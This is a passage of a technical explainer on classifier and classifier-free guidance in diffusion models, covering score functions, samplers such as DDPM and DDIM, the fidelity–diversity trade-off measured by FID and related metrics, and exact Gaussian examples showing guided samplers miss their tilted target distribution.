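# Guidance and composition in diffusion models as a model of behavioural steering

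## How diffusion models generate, and what it means to steer them

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by removing noise. It starts with an array of random numbers and, over many small steps, turns it into an image, a video, a sound recording or the structure of a molecule. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative AI, calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's leading systems.

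Someone using such a model usually wants a particular kind of output, such as a picture of a dog with no text across it. One way to get it is to train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that training sets). Behavioural steering instead changes what a trained model does at run time, without changing its weights. A new prompt does this in a loose sense, but most steering methods act on numbers that the model computes while producing its output. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "steering" this way when it describes adding an extra term to each generation step.

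Diffusion models are useful for studying steering because a steering rule can define an exact target probability distribution. Each of the network's predictions corresponds to a distribution, so adding and weighting predictions corresponds to a formula that combines distributions. Researchers can then check whether the model's outputs follow the distribution given by that formula. For simple enough data, they can do this without an experiment. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions for which the generation equations can be solved by hand, and compares the exact output with the exact target. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison by drawing samples from two-dimensional distributions whose correct shape is known.

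### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training needs clean examples and a recipe for spoiling them. Let $x_0$ be a clean example, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and let $\epsilon$ be Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy version at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

As the noise level rises, $a_t$ falls from close to 1, where the photograph is nearly intact, to close to 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 levels.

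Each training step picks an example and a noise level at random, draws some noise and mixes it into the example at that level. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, and outputs a prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between $\hat\epsilon$ and the noise that was added. No training step generates a whole image.

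A noise prediction also gives an estimate of the clean example, since one can subtract the predicted noise and rescale:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{a_t}.$$

Generation can't stop after one step from pure noise, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the clean examples that could lie behind $x_t$. Suppose the data consist of just two values, −1 and +1, equally common, and the noisy value is 0.5. If noise makes up 99% of the variance, the best estimate of the clean value is about 0.05, which is neither of the two. If noise makes up 10%, the best estimate is above 0.999. An image estimated from near-pure noise is blurry for the same reason.

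A diffusion model generates an image in small steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, moves the noisy image slightly toward that estimate, and estimates again at a slightly lower noise level. Lai and colleagues describe the early steps as setting the global structure and the later ones as adding fine detail.

### The score and the energy

Steering depends on a second way to read the network's output, in terms of the score. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability density of noisy examples at level $t$, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which points in the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable fastest.

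Getting from the noise prediction to the score takes two steps. If the clean example $x_0$ is known, $x_t$ follows a Gaussian centred on $a_t x_0$, and the gradient of its log-density is

$$-\frac{x_t - a_t x_0}{\sigma_t^2} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_t}.$$

During generation $x_0$ is unknown, so one averages both sides over the clean examples that could have produced $x_t$. The left side becomes the score of the whole noisy distribution. The right side becomes the average noise divided by $-\sigma_t$, and the average noise is exactly what training teaches the network to predict. Hence

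$$\hat\epsilon(x_t, t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_x \log p_t(x_t).$$

In the two-value example, the score at 0.5 is about −0.5 when noise makes up 99% of the variance, which pulls the sample toward the middle. When noise makes up 10%, the score is about +4.5, which pulls it strongly toward the upper value. The score depends on the noise level, and at high noise it can point away from where the sample will end up.

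The score can also be described in terms of energy, a concept from physics. Any density can be written as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the energy $E$ is low where $x$ is probable, and the constant $Z$ makes the total probability one. Energy is therefore minus the log-probability, up to a constant, and the score is the negative gradient of the energy. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, since it sums over every possible picture, but it does not depend on $x$ and so drops out of the gradient. Multiplying two distributions adds their energies, and therefore their scores, which is why arithmetic on predictions is meaningful. The constant still matters because it keeps the total probability at one, so lowering the energy of some outputs takes probability away from all the others, as Lai and colleagues stress.

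This picture is exact for true scores but only approximate for learned ones. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that an unconstrained network can output any field of arrows, including one that is not the slope of any energy. A standard diffusion network also estimates only the slope of the energy, not its height. Du and colleagues note that this rules out some ways of combining models, because those methods depend on how probable an output is.

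### A random sampler and a deterministic one

The procedure that turns predictions into a finished output is the sampler. Two samplers recur throughout the research on steering, and one formula covers both:

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\hat x_0 + \sqrt{\sigma_{t-1}^2 - s_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + s_t z.$$

The first term is the estimated clean image, scaled for the next noise level. The second puts back some of the predicted noise, and the third adds fresh random noise $z$. The number $s_t$ sets how much of the noise at each step is new.

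With one particular positive value of $s_t$, this is DDPM, the sampler of Ho and colleagues, named after their paper's title. It adds new randomness at every step, so two runs from the same starting noise produce different images. With $s_t = 0$, it is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. The only randomness in DDIM is the starting noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same image.

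DDIM needs no new training. Song and colleagues observed that the training objective depends only on how noisy $x_t$ is relative to $x_0$, not on how one noisy version leads to the next. One trained network can therefore serve a whole family of samplers, including ones that skip most of the noise levels. The motive was speed. By their account, sampling 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels with DDPM took around 20 hours on a graphics card of the time, and DDIM produced high-quality samples 10 to 50 times faster. Lai and colleagues describe later, much faster methods that train a network to imitate a slow diffusion model in a few steps, or even one.

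Without guidance (a change to the prediction at each step that makes the output fit a condition more strongly), DDPM and DDIM generate the same distribution, even though DDPM keeps adding noise and DDIM does not. In the limit of very small steps, DDPM moves twice as far along the score as DDIM. Bradley and Nakkiran restate the known result that a DDPM step is then a DDIM step plus a step of Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves a sample along the score and adds a matching amount of noise. The Langevin step moves individual samples, but if the population already has the right distribution, the push toward probable regions and the spreading from the noise cancel, so the distribution stays the same. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) derives the general result that the random and deterministic processes have the same distribution at every noise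 level, though they follow different paths.

The result assumes exact scores and an exact solution of the equations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, in practice, errors from the network and from finite steps affect the two kinds of sampler differently. Song and colleagues found that DDIM gave better images than DDPM when both used far fewer steps than the original thousand. The equivalence is still a useful baseline, because if two samplers agree without steering but differ with it, the output depends on the sampler as well as the steering rule.

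### Predictions with and without a condition

The model described so far generates anything that resembles its training data. A user can request something specific by supplying a condition $c$, such as a class label or a text prompt, as an extra input. The network then estimates the conditional score $\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c)$, the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable among examples that fit the condition.

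Ho and Salimans get the unconditional score from the same network. During training, they replace the condition with a blank symbol at some fixed probability, so the network also learns to predict noise for the data as a whole. At run time, one can get both predictions by running the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the condition and once with the blank. Two separate networks would also work, but Ho and Salimans chose one because it is simple and adds no parameters.

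Running a standard sampler with the conditional prediction should, in principle, produce outputs that follow $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of real examples that fit the condition. Bradley and Nakkiran report that, in practice, text-to-image models used this way tend to produce incoherent pictures that do not match the prompt well, even at large scale and for reasons that remain unclear. Guidance, the standard remedy, uses the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions.

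### Measuring the output

Researchers rarely know the distribution of real images, so they judge steering by summary measures. Some of these measures separate fidelity (how good each output is) from diversity (how much the outputs vary) better than others.

The most common is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. It uses Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the labelled photograph collection ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers called features. One fits a Gaussian to the features of the real images, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$, and another to those of the generated images, with $m'$ and $C'$. The distance between the two, in a form equivalent to the one that Lee and Kim (2026) give in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, is

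$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m' \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,C + \mathrm{Tr}\,C' - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{C C'},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

A lower FID is better, and the score depends on which real images the generated ones are compared against. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out images.

FID depends heavily on what the classifier's features record. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that features built for recognition largely ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice at once, and that real features are often far from Gaussian. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) says that FID can mislead on subjects unlike ImageNet's, such as human faces, and cites a case where FID rated diffusion models' faces lower than human judges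 did.

A more basic difficulty for steering is that FID can get worse while every image gets better. Lee and Kim show this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, measured against the COCO collection of everyday photographs. Stronger guidance raises the average ImageReward, a learned estimate of how much people would like an image for its prompt, but steadily worsens FID. Adding sampling steps also raises ImageReward and worsens FID, and in that case they traced the cause. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in feature space, running from cluttered scenes toward simple pictures of one subject. The increase therefore reflected a real shift in the distribution, though hardly one that a viewer would call a defect. Because steering is supposed to shift the distribution, a sampler that matched a deliberately narrowed target perfectly could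 still score worse than one with no steering.

The Inception Score uses the same classifier and no real images. It is high when the classifier puts most of its probability on one label for each image and the labels vary across the set. Variety within a label doesn't raise the score, so a model that produced one easily recognisable picture per class would score very well. Ho and Salimans note that the measure favours easily classified images by design, and that an earlier guidance method raised it but reduced diversity. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) describes a stress test that deliberately over-optimised Inception-based measures, improving the scores without making the images look better.

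Precision, a proxy for realism, is the share of generated images that fall close to some real image in feature space. Recall, a proxy for coverage, is the share of real images that fall close to some generated one. A sampler that repeatedly returns a few superb images has high precision and low recall, which a single score could hide. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) argues for separate measures for this reason, but finds the existing ones unreliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran the leading pairs of such measures through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. One test places real and generated points on the surfaces of two spheres of different sizes. The sets never touch, so precision and recall should both be low. In high dimensions, many measures give the right result when one particular set is on the larger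 sphere, but the wrong result when the sets are swapped. Precision and recall can still show the direction of a trade-off, but small differences in them deserve little weight.

### What a language model offers instead

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it and repeats. The logarithms of these probabilities can be added and subtracted much as a diffusion model's scores can, so arithmetic on predictions also works for language models. A language model supplies the probabilities themselves, not just their slope, but only for the next token rather than for the whole text at once. To compute them, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can also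 intervene on the activations, for example by adding a fixed direction called a steering vector. This changes the next-token probabilities, but it does not by itself define a target distribution to check the result against.

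## Steering toward one condition

Guidance needs a direction in which to move an image so that it fits its condition better. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) took this direction from an image classifier, scaling up an idea from earlier small experiments. Their method, classifier guidance, was succeeded by classifier-free guidance, which gets the direction from the diffusion model itself and is now standard.

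### Adding a classifier's gradient

Bayes' rule connects the images that fit a condition to images in general: $p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)/p(c)$. The factor $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has label $c$, which is what a classifier estimates. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes $p(c)$, since it does not depend on $x$:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x).$$

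The first term on the right is the score from an unconditional diffusion model. The second is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel so that the label becomes more probable. Classifier guidance multiplies this second term by the guidance strength $\gamma$. In terms of the noise prediction, the change is

$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon(x_t) - \gamma\,\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(c \mid x_t),$$

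and DDIM can use $\hat\epsilon_\gamma$ directly. For DDPM, which draws each new image from a Gaussian with some mean and covariance $\Sigma$, Dhariwal and Nichol derive an equivalent rule that shifts the mean by $\gamma\Sigma$ times the classifier gradient. The shift is an approximation. It assumes that the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line over the width of one step, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

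With an exact diffusion model and classifier, $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary conditional sampling. A larger $\gamma$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $\gamma$, which gives more relative weight to images with higher label probabilities. An image with a label probability of 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.6 at $\gamma = 1$, and about 58 times the weight at $\gamma = 10$.

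Dhariwal and Nichol found that they needed the exaggeration when they guided an unconditional model of ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. At $\gamma = 1$, the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At $\gamma = 10$, the probability rose to nearly 100%, the corgi pictures looked like corgis, and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0.

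The result at $\gamma = 1$ is an early case of a steering formula not achieving its stated objective. In theory, an unconditional diffusion model guided at this setting should match one trained with class labels. But the guided model's FID was worse than the 26.2 of the unguided unconditional model, and the labelled model had an FID of 10.9 without guidance.

One can also add the classifier gradient to a model that takes the label as input. The conditional score already contains one copy of the gradient, so adding $w$ more copies gives $\gamma = 1 + w$. Ho and Salimans point out that the two methods give the same result in theory, but Dhariwal and Nichol got their best images by guiding the conditional model.

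### When a classifier's gradient is reliable

The classifier has to work at every noise level, including the almost pure noise of the first steps. Ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, so a user can't download one and plug it in. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on images with the same added noise as the diffusion model's training data.

An alternative that avoids training a classifier on noisy images is to give an ordinary classifier the current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, explain that this loses the smoothing that comes from training on noisy images, where the classifier learns something like an average over many small disturbances of each image. They prove that if a loss never exceeds $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of size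 $\sigma$ has a slope of at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, however abruptly the original loss changes.

One experiment compared a noise-trained classifier with a standard ResNet-50 classifier by following each one's gradient for 1,000 steps from random backgrounds, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced recognisable traces of the target birds, while ResNet-50 did not. In another test, ResNet-50 guided a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird". One run reached a low classifier loss but did not produce the bird.

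*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes how ordinary classifiers can also become highly confident while an image is still half-formed. Once the label's probability is close to 1, the gradient of its logarithm is close to zero, so the remaining steps are almost unguided.

The failed bird resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to an image that sharply changes a classifier's output while a person sees little difference. Attackers find such changes by following the classifier's gradient, and classifier guidance follows the same gradient at every step. Ho and Salimans also worried that guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score by fooling classifiers in general, since both scores depend on an image classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without getting adversarial examples.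 Their scores alone could not have settled the question, but their corgi images support the claim for a noise-trained classifier.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, work out when good classification implies a good gradient. Standard training makes the predicted label probabilities accurate, but guidance uses their slope. The two can come apart completely. Suppose that the true probability is $p(c \mid x)$ and the classifier's version has a fine ripple:

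$$\hat p_n(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,\bigl(1 + \delta_n \sin(n x_1)\bigr),$$

where $x_1$ is one coordinate of the input. The error in the probability is about $\delta_n$, while the error in the slope is about $n\delta_n$. With $\delta_n = 1/n$, faster ripples make the classifier ever more accurate and leave the slope just as wrong. In a 50-dimensional simulation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, fell from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$. The mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With $\delta_n = 1/\sqrt n$, the classifier still improved, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

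This can't happen if the classifier is smooth, meaning that its log-probability has slopes and curvature no larger than the true one could have. A KL divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ then limits the mean squared gradient error to roughly $d\varepsilon/\sigma_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how rare the label is. Sahu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved in general, so halving the guaranteed error requires a fourfold reduction in KL divergence.

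A test of the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared two noise-trained classifiers that differed only in their activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers). One used smooth functions and the other used functions with kinks. Their accuracies were 0.867 and 0.861 and their losses were almost identical, but a separate classifier recognised more of the digits generated with guidance from the smooth classifier.

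The theorem is less reassuring for large image models than the experiment might suggest. Sahu and colleagues say that some of their conditions may fail for typical deep networks. Their bound on the error of the finished samples also multiplies the gradient error by $\gamma^2$ and divides by the label's frequency to the power $\gamma$. For one of 1,000 equally common classes at $\gamma = 2$, the division alone makes the bound a million times larger. The practical advice to choose a guiding classifier for smoothness as well as accuracy is more useful than the number.

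The classifier's effect is clearest in one dimension. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, used data in two narrow clusters, at −1 and +1, and changed the classifier while keeping the diffusion model and starting noise fixed. With a linear classifier at $\gamma = 1$, a sizeable share of samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. Stronger guidance bent the samples' paths away from the decision boundary, the region where the classifier can't tell the classes apart.

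### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier-free guidance removes the extra network by using Bayes' rule in the other direction. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p_t(x),$$

so the difference between a conditional and an unconditional score can stand in for the classifier's gradient. Substituting it into the guidance rule and writing $\varnothing$ for the blank condition gives

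$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

The blank (unconditional) prediction is the reference prediction that guidance subtracts here. At $\gamma = 0$ the condition has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1, it extrapolates past the conditional prediction along the line from the blank one.

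Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$. Their $w$ measures only the guidance added to ordinary conditional sampling, so $\gamma = 1 + w$, and $w = 0$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Papers use both conventions, so a "guidance scale of 1" can mean either no added guidance or $\gamma = 2$.

Training differs from that of an ordinary conditional model only in the second step:

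1. Draw an image and its condition from the training data.
2. With a fixed probability, replace the condition with the blank.
3. Add noise and train the network to predict it as usual, with the condition or the blank as an extra input.

In tests at 64 by 64 pixels, Ho and Salimans found that blanking the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and that 50% was consistently worse. The network apparently needs only a small part of its capacity for the unconditional task.

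To generate an image:

1. Start from Gaussian noise.
2. Run the network on the current image with the condition.
3. Run it on the same image with the blank.
4. Combine the two predictions with the formula for $\hat\epsilon_\gamma$.
5. Give the result to the sampler, such as DDPM or DDIM, in place of the usual prediction, and move to the next lower noise level.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

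Classifier-free guidance requires two passes through the large network at every step. Classifier guidance may run faster, because a separate classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model. Ho and Salimans allowed for this when they compared the methods on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. With 256 steps, their best FID was 2.43, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model with about as many steps. With 128 steps, which made the amount of computation comparable, their best FID was 3.02. The lasting advantage of classifier-free guidance was simplicity, since it requires changing about one line of code in training and one in sampling.

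*IB-Flow* (2026) notes that guidance still doubles the computation. Developers now often avoid this through distillation, which trains a faster student network to imitate a slower model. In *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026), the student learns from predictions that already include guidance, which moves some of the steering from run time into the student's weights.

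### The implicit classifier

The formula for classifier-free guidance contains a classifier, although the method doesn't train one. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p_t(x \mid c)/p_t(x)$ is proportional to the probability of the condition given the image, which Ho and Salimans call the implicit classifier. An image has a high ratio if it is much more common among images that fit the condition than among images in general.

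Guidance pushes hardest on samples that look least like what the user asked for, as the two-value data show. Suppose the condition is "the clean value is +1" and the noisy value is 0.5. When noise makes up 99% of the variance, the implicit classifier gives the condition a probability of about 0.52, and the difference between the two scores is about 0.1, a mild push upward. When noise makes up 10%, the probability is above 0.999 and the difference is almost zero, because the sample almost certainly meets the condition already. At the same 10% noise level, a noisy value of −0.5 gives a probability below 0.0001 and a difference of about 19.

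The implicit classifier also gives the distribution that the formula suggests, called the tilted distribution. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes it at each noise level as

$$\tilde p_t(x \mid c) \propto p_t(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p_t(x \mid c)}{p_t(x)}\right)^{\gamma - 1},$$

which is the same as $p_t(x \mid c)^\gamma\, p_t(x)^{1-\gamma}$. Guidance above $\gamma = 1$ favours images that are distinctive of the condition, over and above being typical of it. A standard guided sampler does not actually produce this distribution for clean images, even with exact scores.

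An unconstrained network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two learned predictions "is not in general the (scaled) gradient of any classifier". They also see no guarantee that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model would perform well, and cite earlier work in which classifiers trained directly usually did better.

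Later researchers have used diffusion models as classifiers. The procedure in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each candidate label, repeats this over many noise samples and picks the label with the lowest average error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) does the same with Stable Diffusion 2 to study the biases of such classifiers. This work supports the idea that a conditional diffusion model contains usable information about labels. The caution about gradients still applies, because the procedure compares the sizes of errors and doesn't require the difference between predictions to be a gradient.

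Ho and Salimans used the same caution to defend their method. They argued that following a guidance direction that isn't a classifier's gradient can't be an adversarial attack on a classifier, so high classifier-based scores don't require such an attack. The argument is reasonable for Inception-v3, since no image classifier takes part in generation. But the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions can still contain errors, and a larger $\gamma$ multiplies those too. Zhao and Schwing found that classifier-free guidance bends paths away from the boundary between classes much as classifier guidance does. In their one-dimensional tests, classifier-free guidance distorted the paths strongly at a scale of 2.5, while classifier guidance changed them only slightly at a scale of 4.

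### The first measurements of the tradeoff

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance strength by generating 50,000 images at each of many settings, from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 5$. The figures below are for their ImageNet model at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps. They date from 2022 and are of little use for judging the quality of current models, but they were the first measurement of how classifier-free guidance trades one property of the images for another.

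| $\gamma$ | $w$ in the paper | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The two measures agree only at the start. Going from $\gamma = 1$ to 1.3 cuts FID by two thirds and nearly doubles the Inception Score. By $\gamma = 2$, FID is slightly worse than with no guidance, and at $\gamma = 5$ it is about three times as bad, while the Inception Score keeps climbing. The 64-by-64 model followed the same pattern, with its best FID at $\gamma = 1.1$. (The paper's text describes FID as decreasing between the extremes, but its tables show it increasing.)

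FID is best at weak guidance because it compares the distribution of generated images with that of real ones. A little guidance removes malformed and ambiguous pictures, which brings the generated set closer to the real one. Stronger guidance mostly removes legitimate variety. The spread of the generated features shrinks below that of the real features, their average shifts toward the most distinctive examples of each class, and both changes worsen FID.

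The Inception Score has no such turning point, because it does not measure variety within a class. The experimenter chooses the labels, so the images cover the same classes at any guidance strength, and stronger guidance makes each image easier to classify. Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect of guidance with three classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions. As they strengthen the guidance, each cloud moves away from the other two, loses its round shape and concentrates in a smaller region.

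*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves something close to the rise in Inception Score. The proof concerns the average of $1/p(c \mid x)$, which is large when some samples hardly fit their condition. Under ordinary conditional sampling with exact scores, this average stays constant from one noise level to the next. The guidance difference points in the direction that lowers $1/p(c \mid x)$ fastest, so adding it reduces the average at every step, by an amount proportional to $\gamma - 1$ and to the squared size of the difference. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) extends the result to guidance by other rewards.

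The guarantee covers only the average, not individual images or their diversity. Because it averages the reciprocal of the classifier probability, low probabilities count most. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the reciprocal by 50, while raising one from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 1. Li and Jiao generated 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at a range of guidance strengths. The average improved as guidance increased, but at every strength they report below $\gamma = 11$, some images had a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts.

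Precision and recall show the loss of diversity more directly. As Dhariwal and Nichol raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 to 11 by applying classifier guidance to their conditional model, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.82 to 0.88, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 to 0.32. These measures are unreliable for small differences, but a fall in recall of about half is large. FID was again best at $\gamma = 2$, at 4.59.

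Later models still benefit from weak guidance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the ImageNet FID of DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, improves from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at $\gamma = 1.5$. Such figures don't reliably indicate what strength a user would choose for a single picture, because one picture can't show how much variety the model has lost.

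Some drawbacks of guidance are visible even in single images, such as the saturated colours Ho and Salimans noticed in their strongly guided samples. They were more concerned about widespread use of such models. They wrote that "there may be negative impacts in deployed models" because diversity matters in applications where "certain parts of the data are underrepresented". A sampler that favours the most distinctive examples of a class will tend to drop the unusual ones first.

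## What a guided sampler produces

At any single noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of the tilted distribution at that level. But the finished images do not follow the tilted distribution for clean images, $p(x \mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$, even with exact scores and infinitely small steps.

### Why the order of operations matters

Ordinary sampling works because the score at each noise level is the score of the same clean distribution with that amount of noise added. To generate the tilted distribution, a sampler would need the scores obtained by tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the distributions after noise has been added.

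Multiplying two densities and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first. Suppose two Gaussian densities each have mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), so the product has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.5. If the noise is added first, each density has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. A sampler that used the second result instead of the first would pull samples toward the centre 1.5 times as strongly as it should.

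Du and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2023. Bradley and Nakkiran note that much of the literature still ignores it and give an example in which one can calculate its size.

### An example with an exact answer

In their example, the condition $c$ is itself a number drawn from $N(0,1)$, and the data point $x$ is $c$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Over all conditions, $x$ follows $N(0,2)$. Given $c = 0$, it follows $N(0,1)$. Substituting these into the tilting formula gives

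$$p(x \mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma} \propto e^{-\gamma x^2/2}\,e^{-(1-\gamma)x^2/4} = e^{-(\gamma+1)x^2/4},$$

a Gaussian with variance $2/(\gamma+1)$.

To find what the samplers produce, suppose that noising simply adds variance $t$ without shrinking the data. The noisy variances are then $1+t$ and $2+t$, and the guided score is

$$-x\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+t} + \frac{1-\gamma}{2+t}\right).$$

Guided DDIM follows half this score as $t$ falls, so $x$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(1+t)^\gamma (2+t)^{1-\gamma}}$. If generation starts from very high-variance noise, the final samples have variance $2^{1-\gamma}$. Guided DDPM follows the full score and adds fresh noise, and its samples have variance $(2 - 2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$.

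| $\gamma$ | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Without guidance all three agree. With it, both samplers produce too narrow a distribution, and they disagree with each other. (The paper's text says that at large $\gamma$ the DDPM variance is about twice the tilted one, but its formulas give about half.)

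The error amounts to using the wrong guidance strength. Guided DDIM at strength $\gamma$ produces the tilted distribution for strength $2^\gamma - 1$, so a setting of 7.5 has the effect of 180. Guided DDPM at 7.5 has the effect of about 13. The cause is the same as in the small case. At $\gamma = 3$ and $t = 1$, the tilted distribution with noise added has variance 1.5, but the guided score belongs to a distribution with variance 1.2.

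Changing the guidance strength can't always correct the error. Bradley and Nakkiran also tried two well-separated clusters of variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, with the condition selecting the lower one. Every point in the lower cluster is already almost certain to meet the condition, so tilting hardly changes the distribution, which stays close to $N(-3,1)$ at any $\gamma$ above 1. The guided samples still moved away from −3, and with DDIM they also formed a lopsided, non-Gaussian distribution.

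### Denoising and sharpening

For guided DDPM, Bradley and Nakkiran prove a more general result about what each step does. Since DDPM moves along the score twice as far as DDIM, one can split the guided score into two halves, with $s_c$ for the conditional score and $s$ for the unconditional one:

$$\gamma s_c + (1-\gamma)s = \tfrac12 s_c + \tfrac12\bigl[(2\gamma-1)s_c + (2-2\gamma)s\bigr].$$

The first half is an unguided DDIM step for the conditional distribution. The bracket is a guided score of strength $2\gamma - 1$. Together with the fresh noise that DDPM adds, it makes one step of Langevin dynamics on the noisy tilted distribution of that strength. In the limit of small steps, guided DDPM therefore alternates between denoising toward the conditional distribution and sharpening toward a strongly tilted one. At $\gamma = 7.5$, the sharpening step has strength 14.

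Samples don't fully reach the sharper distribution, because Langevin dynamics needs many steps to settle and guided DDPM takes only one before the noise level changes. Bradley and Nakkiran checked the equivalence on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, by comparing 200 guided DDPM steps with 100 pairs of denoising and sharpening steps. Guidance looked about equally strong in both sets of images. More sharpening steps per noise level tended to improve the images and made the guidance look stronger, as expected if one step is too few to reach the sharper distribution.

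The theorem does not cover guided DDIM, which is more widely used. It also does not explain why the two samplers often produce similar pictures when they can differ so much in theory. In an experiment with three clusters, the two outputs became more alike when the clusters overlapped more, which may help explain the similarity.

It is also unclear how much of the visible benefit of guidance comes from the distribution it targets. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible causes. People may prefer the output of an ideal guided sampler, or guidance may reduce the errors caused by an imperfect network. To illustrate the second, they trained a small network to estimate the score of a conditional distribution with twelve narrow clusters, one of which held nearly half the probability. Without guidance, the network's samples differed noticeably from those made with exact scores. At $\gamma =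 3$, both sets of samples concentrated around the main cluster, where the network was most accurate.

### Samples at the edge of a condition

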